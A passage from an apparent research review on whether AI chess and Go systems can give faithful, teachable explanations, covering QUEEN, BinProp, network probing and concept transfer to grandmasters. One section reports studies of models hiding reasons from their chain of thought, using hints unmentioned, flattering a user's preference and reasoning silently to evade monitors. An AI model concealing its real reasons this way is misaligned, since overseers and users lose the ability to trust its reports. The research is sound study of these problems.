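*Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) presents QUEEN, a system that does discuss such moves. It joins a chess network from the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero to a small language model, with extra layers that let the language model use the network's internal representation of the position as it writes. Each explanation has several paragraphs of analysis, followed by the best move, the main line, a short list of promising moves and an evaluation. The analysis is supposed to cover why the best move is best and what is wrong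 with the others.

QUEEN learned the format from examples by GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, and then improved by looking one move ahead. It picked three promising moves in a position and explained the position that each move led to. Another language model merged the three explanations into one for the original position. The program discarded the merged explanation if Stockfish found its main line worse than QUEEN's old one, and QUEEN trained on the rest. After seven rounds, QUEEN's rating had risen from 1782 to 2697. The 2697 rating comes from 32 games against engines and is on Lichess's scale, where the median grandmaster has 2730 at fast chess. Gemini-3.1-Pro, the best general language model in the comparison, reached 2201.

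In one example, QUEEN recommends moving White's queen to c2. Black brings out a bishop, White brings a rook to the centre, Black brings out the other bishop, and White then pushes the e-pawn to e4. In QUEEN's analysis, the tempting immediate push lets Black exchange pawns, move a knight to g4 and take a white bishop, which leaves Black slightly better. A club player can learn from this that the push is the right idea but needs preparation.

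She might also notice that in the recommended line, Black still exchanges pawns on e4 and the knight could still jump to g4. QUEEN's explanation includes no reason why that would now be worse for Black. It also describes a black knight on f8 as "still on its starting square", but Black's knights start on b8 and g8.

For a second version, Bhaskar and colleagues used a program instead of GPT-5.6-Sol to write the first training examples, and included tempting mistakes more deliberately. They argue that a model can't learn to reject tempting moves from explanations that contain only best play. The program therefore took moves from Maia-1100, a network that predicts what a fairly weak human would play, and added them and the replies to them to the engine's tree. Stockfish then checked the lines, and the program marked a move as a mistake if it lowered the expected score by at least ten percentage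 points. The program wrote the refutation using ready-made phrases, and called one line better than another only after presenting all the replies in the tree that the comparison depended on. This version started at 2115 and reached 2497 after three rounds, when the main version was at 2346. The two versions also differed in other ways, so the human mistakes may not be the reason for the gap.

These ratings show that QUEEN's moves are good, but not that its explanations are. It chose a first move that wasn't a mistake in 92 per cent of tactical puzzles, but only 69 per cent of its main lines were free of mistakes to the end, so a player who followed them would often be misled. No human readers evaluated the explanations. GPT-5.6-Sol graded the prose on a scale of 1 to 5 and gave QUEEN 4.45 for fluency but only 2.76 for the correct use of chess ideas, compared with 3.61 for its own explanations.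 Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and think that false claims about motifs can remain after explanations are merged. Stockfish can reject a bad move, but it can't check whether a claimed fork is really a fork.

### Five ingredients

An explanation that a weaker player can follow seems to need five things, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

- The next move, stated exactly. Motif names without moves did nothing for o3, and masking the moves in Parfenova's explanations removed nearly all their value to the reader.
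- The opponent's main replies, with an answer to each. The students' scores with AI-written descriptions fell from 0.604 to 0.513 when the opponent could leave the main line, and players in the experiment by Poulidis and colleagues got worse as soon as the advice stopped.
- The goal, meaning what the moves are supposed to achieve. The only group that clearly learned from Das and Chernova's reasons was the one that could see captures, checks and checkmates coming. A wrong goal can mislead, too. A student who expects to be a queen ahead may think she has blundered when the rook takes back.
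- The idea that links the moves. This is for the replies that the explanation leaves out. Adding motif names to the tree didn't improve o3's descriptions, which mostly tacked the names on at the end. But the book's solutions, which are short and built around an idea, held up better than o3's when the opponent left the main line.
- The reason the tempting alternative fails. This has the weakest support, because nobody has given players the same explanation with and without it. The case for it is mainly that a player who still believes in her own move may well play it.

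Some further evidence supports tying the idea to particular pieces. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, taught forks and pins to people who knew the basic rules. After a mistake, some read that the right move was "the most advantageous", and others read that it forked the king and rook with a pawn. The second group did better than the first on new puzzles without help. But it didn't do significantly better than people who read no explanations, so this evidence is weak.

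A short paragraph could give the club player all five ingredients. Suppose (the details are invented) that the black knight she captured was guarding a weak pawn. She might read: "You want to win the pawn behind the knight. First put your king in the corner. If the knight moves away, take the pawn. If Black guards the pawn again with the rook, put your own rook on the file it has left. If you take the knight at once, Black takes back with check along the diagonal and uses the extra move to save the pawn. So get your king off that diagonal before you exchange anything."

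She could act on this explanation and use its last sentence in other games, but she couldn't tell from it whether Black has a third reply that spoils the plan. The explanation would sound just as convincing if taking the pawn were a mistake and the king move were a blunder.

### What happens when the description is wrong?

Cui and colleagues measured how well students could follow a description. The students had it in front of them the whole time and were scored on playing good moves, whether or not they knew why the moves were good or had any reason to trust them. The studies by Das and Chernova and by Shymanski and colleagues came closer to measuring understanding, because they tested players on new positions without the help. None of these studies tested whether players could verify a strategy. The next section discusses whether a motif that explains one move holds in other positions.

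Researchers could test that by giving some players a wrong description and seeing whether they notice. None of the studies did this with people. The errors in o3's descriptions were accidental, and the empty explanations that Shymanski and colleagues used were true. Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2024), in *Decreasing Differences in Expert Advice*, gave 102 tournament players mostly wrong advice, but it consisted only of evaluations of positions, without moves or reasons. The players ignored most of it, but they also ignored a lot of good advice. With the mostly wrong advice, their accuracy fell slightly, from 42 to 38 per cent in the stronger half and from 31 to 26 per cent in the weaker half.

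There is more evidence when the readers are language models. The bad descriptions by gpt-oss-120b made o3 play worse than it did with no help. Parfenova also tested plausible explanations that belonged to other puzzles. Given only the board, Qwen2.5-32B ranked the correct move among its top three in 42 per cent of puzzles. Adding a brief explanation from the wrong puzzle lowered this to 26 per cent, so the explanation affected the model's ranking even though it was unrelated to the position.

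People may be better at spotting such things, like the student who complained about invented details. But the students gained about 0.09 from written descriptions whose moves were mostly right. If the same students had received confident descriptions of losing moves and scored well below the 0.437 they managed alone, that would have shown they were taking the adviser's word.

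## Does a convincing explanation give the real reason for the move?

Suppose the club player reads that she should move her king to the corner because it is exposed to a check along the diagonal. She sees the diagonal on the board and is convinced. The explanation may also be true, if the check is a real danger, and useful, if she can watch for similar checks in other games. And it may be faithful, meaning that it states what actually led the engine to recommend the move.

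An explanation can have any one of these qualities without the others. When o3 described the fork puzzle, its statement that White would be "a full queen ahead" sounded convincing but was false. The danger on the diagonal could be real but unrelated to the engine's choice, because the engine may have found the check harmless and preferred the king move because of an endgame twelve moves later. The engine's raw calculations would be perfectly faithful, but they wouldn't convince her or teach her anything.

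If she only wants to play better, any true reason for the move will do, even if it isn't the AI's. The AI's real reason matters when she has to decide how much to rely on the advice. The king move may beat the capture only because of one precise move at the end of a long line, and she would never find that move. She would not learn this from an explanation about the diagonal.

Existing tools already produce many statements that are true but irrelevant. DecodeChess, for example, is a program that puts Stockfish's output into sentences. In The Gradient's *Reading the Tea Leaves*, grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who has written books about engine games, says it mixes one very good insight with "about fifty other insights that are not at all relevant". To find the one that matters, he has engines play many games from the same position and works it out himself.

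### Reasons that hold in only one position

In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) devised a test of whether a stated reason for a move is more than a coincidence in one position. They treat a motif as a short computer program that takes a board position and returns true or false, such as one that checks whether the player to move is ahead in material.

They took 100 positions from master games in which the best move kept an advantage of about a pawn and an alternative lost it. (The club player's two moves are 70 centipawns apart, just under the minimum of 75.) Stockfish played on from both moves along several plausible lines and stopped at quiet positions, with no check or obvious capture pending. Positions that followed the best move and kept the advantage are called positives, and those that followed the alternative are called negatives. They gave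 a language model four of each and asked it to propose motifs that were true of the positives and false of the negatives.

That alone is too easy, as one of their examples shows. The best move was a pawn capture on d4, and the alternative was a queen capture on b5. Black had a pawn on d6 in the positives but not in the negatives. "Black has a pawn on d6" therefore separates the two groups and sounds like something a chess coach might mention, but it explains very little about why one side is better.

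Press and Golubev added nearby negatives to expose such motifs. They followed a good line almost to its end and then had the player with the advantage choose a weaker move, which removed the advantage but left the board looking much the same. In this example's nearby negative, the pawn is still on d6, so the motif returns true when it should return false. Press and Golubev call it brittle.

Each motif was then tested on 24 positions that the model had not seen: eight positives, eight negatives and eight nearby negatives. Its score was the lowest of its three success rates, so a motif that was right on every positive and negative but wrong on every nearby negative would score zero.

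Many of the language models' motifs did that. One from Fable 5, an Anthropic model, checked whether White's queen was on d1 and Black's on a5. One from Opus 5 required only that each side have a queen and at least one rook. A minority were much better. One of these, also from Opus 5, scored 87.5 per cent. It checked for a white pawn on the fifth rank or beyond, with no black bishop or knight in White's half of the board.

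Press and Golubev's own method, BinProp, collects motifs before it has a move to explain. It uses 200,000 positions, half of them clearly better for the player to move and half clearly worse. A language model proposes a motif, a program counts how often it holds in each half, and the model uses the result to try again, for a hundred rounds. Being ahead in material holds in 61.5 per cent of the better positions and 5.5 per cent of the worse ones, so BinProp keeps it. It rejects motifs that barely separate the halves or that mostly duplicate a stronger one. To explain a move, it picks the motifs that score best on a combination of general usefulness and fit with the positive and negative examples for that move.

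| Language model | Asked directly | With BinProp |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3.1% | 29.6% |
| Opus 5 | 4.9% | 29.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.5% | 25.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.2% | 20.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.3% | 21.4% |
| Average of all eight models tested | 7.9% | 23.5% |

The improvement is clear for every model except DeepSeek-V4-Pro, where it could be chance. The score is the lowest of three success rates, so 29.6 per cent is not the share of cases in which the explanation is right. A program that answered true or false at random would average about 35 per cent, because its mistakes would be spread evenly, whereas a real motif tends to give the same answer for all the similar boards and so gets a whole group wrong. The scores are useful for comparing methods, but they don't show that even the best method explains very much.

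The motifs' scores seem to measure some chess knowledge. Press and Golubev built simple evaluators out of ten motifs each, and those whose motifs scored higher agreed with Stockfish more often about which of two continuations was better (correlation 0.66).

Fable 5 also wrote plans using the method of Cui and colleagues. These plans scored 2.4 per cent, slightly worse than its direct answers, although similar plans had helped students play better. A plan can apparently help someone follow a strategy in one position without giving a reason she could use in another. However, the test is not quite a fair measure of plans, which mostly describe what to do next.

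### What convinces a chess master

Fifteen titled players compared BinProp's explanations with the models' direct answers, without knowing which was which. In each of 232 comparisons, they chose the one they thought better explained why one position was better than another. They chose BinProp's 59.9 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 48.5 to 70.9). The interval includes 50 per cent, so the players may have had no real preference.

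The chess masters chose the explanation with the higher score about as often, 60.8 per cent of the time. In roughly two choices out of five, a master was more convinced by the reason that held up less well in other positions. Two masters who judged the same pair agreed only 63 per cent of the time. On the questions where all the masters agreed, they picked the higher-scoring explanation in 77.5 per cent of choices, and there the interval (52.9 to 95.2) excludes 50. Club players would probably find it even harder to identify the more general reason, but the study did not include any.

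Press and Golubev state that their score does not measure whether an explanation reproduces the engine's internal reasoning. BinProp couldn't reveal that reasoning, because it works only from the engine's moves and evaluations. Two engines that produced the same moves and evaluations would get the same explanation, even if they worked in completely different ways.

The difference is clearest in their treatment of AlphaGo's Move 37. They had KataGo play eight more moves, four for each side, after Move 37 and after each of three alternatives. BinProp found three motifs that held after Move 37 but not after the alternatives. These may be real differences that a Go player might learn from. But they are not evidence of what happened inside AlphaGo, because they come from another program's lines and a language model's motifs, ten years after the game. Eight moves is also a very short continuation,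 since KataGo's developer says the value of Move 37 may take fifty to a hundred moves to appear.

### Looking inside the network

A neural network processes a position in layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers into another. Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to determine from those numbers whether, for example, a player still has both bishops.

In 2022, McGrath and colleagues studied the internals of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. As Press and Golubev recount, simple probes detected human-defined concepts, including material advantage and the bishop pair. The researchers also searched for patterns without deciding in advance what to look for. They could interpret some, such as those representing which squares the opponent's pieces could reach, but not most of those in the later layers.

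A successful probe shows that the information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it to choose a move. Similarly, a chess player may know that she has both bishops and still choose her move for another reason.

Researchers have to interfere with a network to find out what it uses. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues did this with the network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They switched off the engine's search, so the network had to choose a move in a single pass. In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The researchers wanted to know whether the network chose the knight move because of the rook move.

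Researchers made a small change to the board that altered the best move but that a weaker network hardly reacted to. They then copied the network's numbers for a single square from the altered position into its processing of the original one. If the network's choice got worse, it must have been using the information stored at that square. The square where the player would move next, after the opponent's reply (h4 in the example), was unusually important. Interfering with it in one of the middle layers had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct move from 50 to 13 per cent. For the most sensitive of the squares with no obvious role, the drop was from 50 to about 37 per cent. A probe could also read off the player's next move with 92 per cent accuracy.

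For the puzzle with the knight, "because the rook then gives mate on h4" is convincing, true and probably faithful too. Jenner and colleagues claim that the network looks ahead only for some positions. They chose hard tactical puzzles that Leela's network solved and a weaker version did not. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the look-ahead varies a great deal with the position, can extend up to seven moves, and includes alternative lines as well as the best one.

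Even a mechanism that works may not determine the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela's network would play if its processing stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, the correct move ranked first after an earlier layer but not after the last. Nearly half of these puzzles end in checkmate. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on 8,648 of them and found that the look-ahead still worked much as usual.

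The network's final layers had replaced the correct move with another. In 87 per cent of these puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68 per cent the network played a quiet move instead. Its later layers gave more weight to safe play, such as protecting its own king. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had got wrong.

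Someone who had found the look-ahead and assumed it explained the network's choice would have predicted the wrong move. A faithful explanation of the quiet move would be closer to "this network tends to avoid risk", and no line of play on a screen could convey that. The club player's engine also recommended a quiet king move over a capture, so she might wonder whether it had the same bias. Search offers some protection, because with enough of it the full Leela engine finds the solutions that its network alone misses.

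But search also makes the real reason harder to find. Sadler notes that many of the initial assessments made by older versions of Stockfish were wrong, and that the search then corrected them. The written reasons in Das and Chernova's experiment were faithful to Stockfish's old evaluation formula, but the choice of move may often have depended less on that formula than on the millions of positions the engine searched.

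### Do human concepts survive to the last layer?

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for six human concepts at four depths in another chess network, which plays at grandmaster level without search. One was the knight outpost, a square from which enemy pawns can't easily drive a knight away. In the early layers, their best probes were up to 85 per cent accurate at detecting whether a position illustrated a concept. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had typically fallen to between 50 and 65 per cent.

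Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start. Accuracy on knight outposts fell from 84 to 72 per cent. They report a general drop of 10 to 20 per cent and conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. However, most of the drops they list are smaller than that, and they had only 40 Chess960 positions for each concept.

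They interpret the decline in the deeper layers as a drift towards "alien" thinking, but there are less dramatic possibilities. The early layers are close to the board, where an outpost is plainly visible. The later layers have to produce a move, and they may discard whatever they no longer need for that, or keep the concept in a form that these probes cannot detect. Probes therefore provide only weak evidence that a concept is absent when they fail to find it, or that the network uses it when they do.

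Still, much of the playing strength comes from the late layers, at least in Leela. Sandmann and colleagues held a tournament between versions of its network that stopped at different layers. The version that stopped after layer 11 had a rating of 1117, while the complete network, with only three more layers, had 2268. If the two networks are similar in this respect, human concepts are hardest to detect in the layers that add the most playing strength. An explanation in terms of outposts and open files could then accurately describe both the position and something represented in the network's early layers, but leave out what decided the move. The next section describes an attempt to extract some of the missing ideas from AlphaZero and teach them to grandmasters.

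### The adviser's own written reasoning

Unlike a chess network, many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text called the chain of thought. If a language model recommends a strategy, a listener might hope to find the real reasons for it in the chain of thought.

An explanation can reveal the real reason for a move only if the same model chooses the move and explains it. In Cui and colleagues' experiments, o3 described moves that Stockfish had chosen, so its reasoning could at most reveal how it wrote the description. QUEEN is a better candidate because its language model has access to the chess network's internal representation, but nobody checked whether its explanations matched what the network had used to choose its moves.

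*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes between the steps a model took and the reason it gave its answer. Written reasoning may show the steps without showing the reason. For example, a model could list every line it considered before recommending the king move but omit that it chose the move because the user seemed to favour it.

For Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers slipped hints about the answer into questions, and models often used a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper also from 2025 by researchers from many AI companies and institutes, argued that written reasoning still offers a rare chance to spot a model's intention to misbehave. The paper also warned that this chance may be fragile.

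In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had little control over what they wrote while reasoning, which made the text harder to fake. But by November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that some kinds of further training can give models more control over what they do write. The researchers expect written reasoning to reveal less as models improve.

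In December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, similarly reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected. In one of their tests, models had to solve mathematics problems without any written working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Previously tested models were limited to problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

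A model that can do 40 minutes' worth of work without writing out its reasoning may still write down its real reasons, but it no longer needs to do so to reach the answer. For easier problems, the reasons it writes could be made up while it works out the answer separately.

Developers may be able to slow this trend. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe training that rewards a model for reasoning that carries information about its output. The reasoning became more consistent with the output in every setting they tried, and it also became more relevant to the final answer. Consistency alone would not be enough for the club player, because a text can predict a decision simply by naming it, as in Parfenova's experiment, and contain almost no reasons.

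### Explanations and wrong advice

An unfaithful explanation could still protect a listener if it helped her notice when the advice was bad. Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). People judged whether reviews were positive or negative, or answered questions from a law school admission test. They received suggested answers, sometimes with explanations, from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The suggestions improved people's results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

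An example with invented numbers shows how this can go unnoticed. Suppose an AI is right 80 per cent of the time on questions with two possible answers. Without explanations, people accept 90 per cent of its right answers and 50 per cent of its wrong ones, so they end up right 82 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5). With explanations, they accept 95 per cent of the right answers and 70 per cent of the wrong ones. They are still right 82 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.3) and probably feel better informed, but they catch only 30 per cent of the AI's mistakes, down from 50 per cent.

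Fok and Weld, in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), offer a reason for such results. They argue that an explanation improves decisions only if it lets the person verify the answer, so describing how the AI reached the answer does not help unless it makes checking easier. If an AI names the exit to a maze, for example, a person has to solve the maze to check the answer, but if the AI draws the path, she only has to check whether it crosses a wall. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested this and found that in hard mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they could see the path. Fok and Weld think that most real decisions are unlike mazes, and that no style of explanation would make them easy to check.

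As with the maze, the club player can check the knight move to g6 herself. She can set up the position, see that the pawn has to take and that the rook then gives checkmate, and be certain that the move wins without knowing whether Leela's network looked ahead or whether a safety bias nearly led it to choose another move. Most real decisions are more like the king move into the corner. She can confirm that the diagonal is open and that a check is possible, but she can't conclude from either fact that the king move is better than the capture.

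Her situation also differs from that of the people in Bansal and colleagues' study because her adviser is far stronger than she is. When an AI is only as good as the people it advises, they gain from rejecting some of its answers. She would almost always do worse by rejecting Stockfish's recommendations, so accepting all of them is a good policy even if the reasons given are poor. But a language model may add a false claim to a sound recommendation, and she may carry that claim into her next game. An adviser as strong as Stockfish may also aim at something other than her winning, and a convincing explanation would then make her more likely to follow its recommendations.

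## Can people learn ideas that only the machine had?

The engine may prefer the king move because of an idea that human players don't have. Somebody would then have to teach the club player that idea before she could use it. *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) summarises three criteria for machine learning that the AI researcher Donald Michie set out in 1988, the last of which is a standard for this kind of teaching. A system meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve as it gets more data. To meet the strong criterion, it must also write down what it has learned as explicit rules. To meet the ultra-strong criterion, it must teach those rules to a person, who then performs better than someone who studied only the training data.

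Stockfish's network meets only the weak criterion. The ultra-strong criterion is harder to test than it looks, because people who study an explanation also spend that time looking at chess positions, and they learn from the positions too. A fair test needs a second group that studies the same positions without the explanation.

### Correct explanations that did harm

Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues ran the first such test in 2018, using Metagol, a program that learns logical rules from examples. Participants studied a rule briefly, put it away, and were then tested on how accurately they could apply it to new cases. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), they couldn't reliably work out the rule from the examples alone, but they could apply the program's version of it to new cases.

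That task was to sort cases into categories. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) tried the same thing with a game strategy in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*. Their first three trials used noughts and crosses and found no consistent effect, probably in part because most adults already played it well. They then disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, in which players take turns claiming one of nine territories on three islands. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource.

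A program learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves. The rules use pairs, where a pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third place is empty. To win in two moves, a player makes a move that creates two pairs and leaves the opponent with none. The opponent can block only one pair, so the player wins with the other. To win in three, the player creates one pair, and must be able to play the two-move win after the opponent blocks it.

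Participants learned what a pair was, took a first test of 15 positions, practised on nine more and then took a second test of 15. During practice, they all found out which of two moves was right. Half also saw words and pictures, based on the program's rules, explaining why that move was right and how the other went wrong. The main comparison covered 58 people recruited online, 29 in each group, who had middling scores on the first test.

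The explanations made no difference for wins in one move. For wins in two moves, people who had seen the explanations did better than those who had not (p = 0.028). For wins in three moves, they did worse after the explanations than before (p = 0.005), although the rule was correct.

Ai and colleagues propose that an explanation must fit within a "cognitive window". They treat learning as a search among all the rules a person could build from a few templates and basic notions. The number of candidate rules is mⁿp^((1+j)n), where m is the number of templates, p the number of notions, j the most conditions one clause can contain, and n the number of clauses. With the four templates, two notions and two conditions used here, there are 32ⁿ candidates, so each extra clause multiplies the number by 32. Judging by how participants described their own play, those recruited online managed about two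 clauses (1,024 candidates) and a small group of university students about four (roughly a million). The three-move rule has seven clauses (34 billion candidates). Someone who learns only part of such a rule may play worse than she would by her own methods.

The window also depends on effort, because a rule is useful only if applying it takes less work than solving the problem directly. This would explain why nobody gained from the rule for winning in one move.

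The researchers estimated these limits from the same people whose results the limits are meant to explain, so the theory still needs an independent test. The evidence for the harm itself is stronger, though it comes from a single small game. It suggests that a true explanation too long for the club player to take in could leave her worse off than no explanation. Ai and colleagues suggest teaching the parts of a complicated rule first. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) concluded that explanations written by language models were not yet enough to teach people an active learning strategy, a way of choosing which examples to ask about.

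### Finding a concept that has no name

In these experiments, the machine's rules were already in a form that people could read, but AlphaZero's knowledge is in a neural network. An earlier paper, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many concepts in the network that human players already knew. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that players didn't know.

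For each position, one layer of the network produces a list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues assume that a concept corresponds to a list of weights, v, of the same length. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score, v·z, for how strongly the concept is present.

To find the weights without deciding in advance what to look for, they used AlphaZero's own choices. Its search produces a line that it prefers and others that it considers and rejects. If the preferred line is clearly better, there is presumably a reason, and the weights should pick it up. Writing z⁺ₜ for the numbers after t moves of the preferred line and z⁻ₜ for those after t moves of a rejected one, the problem is to

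minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t,

where ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the weights. Keeping this sum small pushes most of the weights to zero, which makes the concept as simple as possible. (Setting every weight to zero would also satisfy the condition as written, so in practice the scores have to differ by some margin.) The problem is convex, which means that a computer can't get stuck on a solution that is only the best in its neighbourhood.

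Suppose the network produced only three numbers for each position, (2, 5, 1) after the preferred move and (2, 3, 4) after the rejected one. The weights (0, 1, 0) give scores of 5 and 3, so the second number is enough to distinguish the two moves. One of the layers Schut and colleagues used in the real network has 16,384 numbers. They compared the preferred line with several rejected ones that branched off at different moves, which made the weights less likely to reflect a coincidental feature of one line. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.

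The researchers searched for ideas in positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves, because these positions probably involved ideas it had learned late in training. Many of the resulting vectors were still useless or familiar, so the researchers applied two filters.

Schut and colleagues used one filter to test whether another network could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the test positions. They trained it on prototypes, which are positions where the concept's weights favour the preferred line at every step, and then tested it on prototypes it hadn't seen. A student trained instead on random positions from AlphaZero's games learned much less. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

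The other filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each concept from the main patterns in the network's numbers, once using patterns from AlphaZero's games and once using patterns from grandmaster games. They kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games always rebuilt it more accurately, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. Out of every thousand candidates, about 17 would survive both filters. Because the test used only what grandmasters had played, not everything they knew, a plan that they understood but considered too risky could pass as new.

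### Four champions

The human learners were four grandmasters, each a current or former world champion in some form of chess. The 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, but their scores are anonymous.

In the first phase, each player attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. In the second, the player saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines. In the third, the player attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told the players which puzzles belonged together or described the concepts in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

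| Grandmaster | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

(For the fourth player, the published table lists a gain of 6 percentage points. That fits 7 out of 16, whereas 7 out of 15 would be a gain of 9.)

In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster developed White's bishop directly to e3. AlphaZero first plays it to g5, where it provokes Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and only then retreats to e3. The pawn move weakens the cover around Black's king, though the detour looks like a waste of time. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and have the better position. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on h7. The grandmaster, who called AlphaZero's move "clever", had solved none of the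 four puzzles on that concept before the lesson and solved two of four afterwards.

Every player improved, which is encouraging, but the evidence is thin. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12. That seems too small, because 13 whole-number changes with this pattern and average have a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain would then be at most about 2.7 standard errors from zero, so chance is still an unlikely explanation, but the result is less certain than it would be with a standard error of 0.12.

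A bigger problem is that all four champions had the lesson, so the study had no comparison group for them, as it did for the student network, and it doesn't meet Michie's standard. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, since random allocation doesn't balance a dozen puzzles very well. The champions may also have learned only to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that players at this level look for unobvious ideas anyway. They could have tested whether this had happened by showing some champions AlphaZero's lines from unrelated puzzles. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

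### What Go professionals learned

There is far more data on Go, but it doesn't come from an experiment. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, looking only at the first 60 moves of each game. For each move, the program KataGo estimated how much lower the player's chance of winning was than if they had played KataGo's choice. The quality of play hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and strong programs became available. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) points out that by October 2017 players could run an open-source program themselves, rather than learning only from AlphaGo's published games.

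Professionals also began to leave known sequences earlier. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence not already in their records. Before 2016, these new moves reduced the player's chance of winning by about 0.61 percentage points more than other moves did. Afterwards the difference was 0.09 points, even though the other moves had also improved by 0.60 points.

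The obvious suspicion is that players simply memorised what the programs played. Shin and colleagues checked this in several ways:

- About 40 per cent of the moves matched KataGo's choice. When the researchers left these out, the remaining moves still showed the improvement.
- By move 21, 99 per cent of games had reached a sequence that was new to the records. Players couldn't have memorised the best move in such positions, but their moves from 21 to 50 improved too.
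- Replies improved even immediately after an opponent had departed from KataGo's preferred sequence, where a memorised line would have run out.
- The researchers added 600,000 moves from games that the program played against itself, dated as if they had come before AlphaGo. If players had only been copying moves like these, their own new moves would no longer have counted as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

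Memorising moves therefore can't account for the whole improvement. Players may have memorised something more general, such as a shape that works in many positions, but using it in the right place takes judgement. The professionals seem to have gained some understanding, in this report's sense, because they made better decisions in situations that no program had shown them. They may not have been able to put that understanding into words, which would fit the view of KataGo's developer that players get their feel for such moves mainly by practising.

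The Go evidence also lacks a comparison group of professionals without engines, but the timing makes another cause unlikely. We can't tell from this evidence how much an amateur would gain, because the data cover only professionals.

### New words or a better tutor

If the learner isn't good enough to pick up a concept from examples, someone has to explain it to her in words. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that this will require new words. Chess players can discuss a game quickly because they have words like "fork" and "pin". Using a familiar word for a machine's concept can mislead, since people assume the concept is the same as their own. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long enough description in ordinary language might also work, but ask the reader to imagine describing a house every time instead of using the word.

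The method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and adjusts only the numbers that represent that word. It starts with pairs of answers, one preferred and one not, and changes the numbers until a request that contains the word tends to produce the preferred kind.

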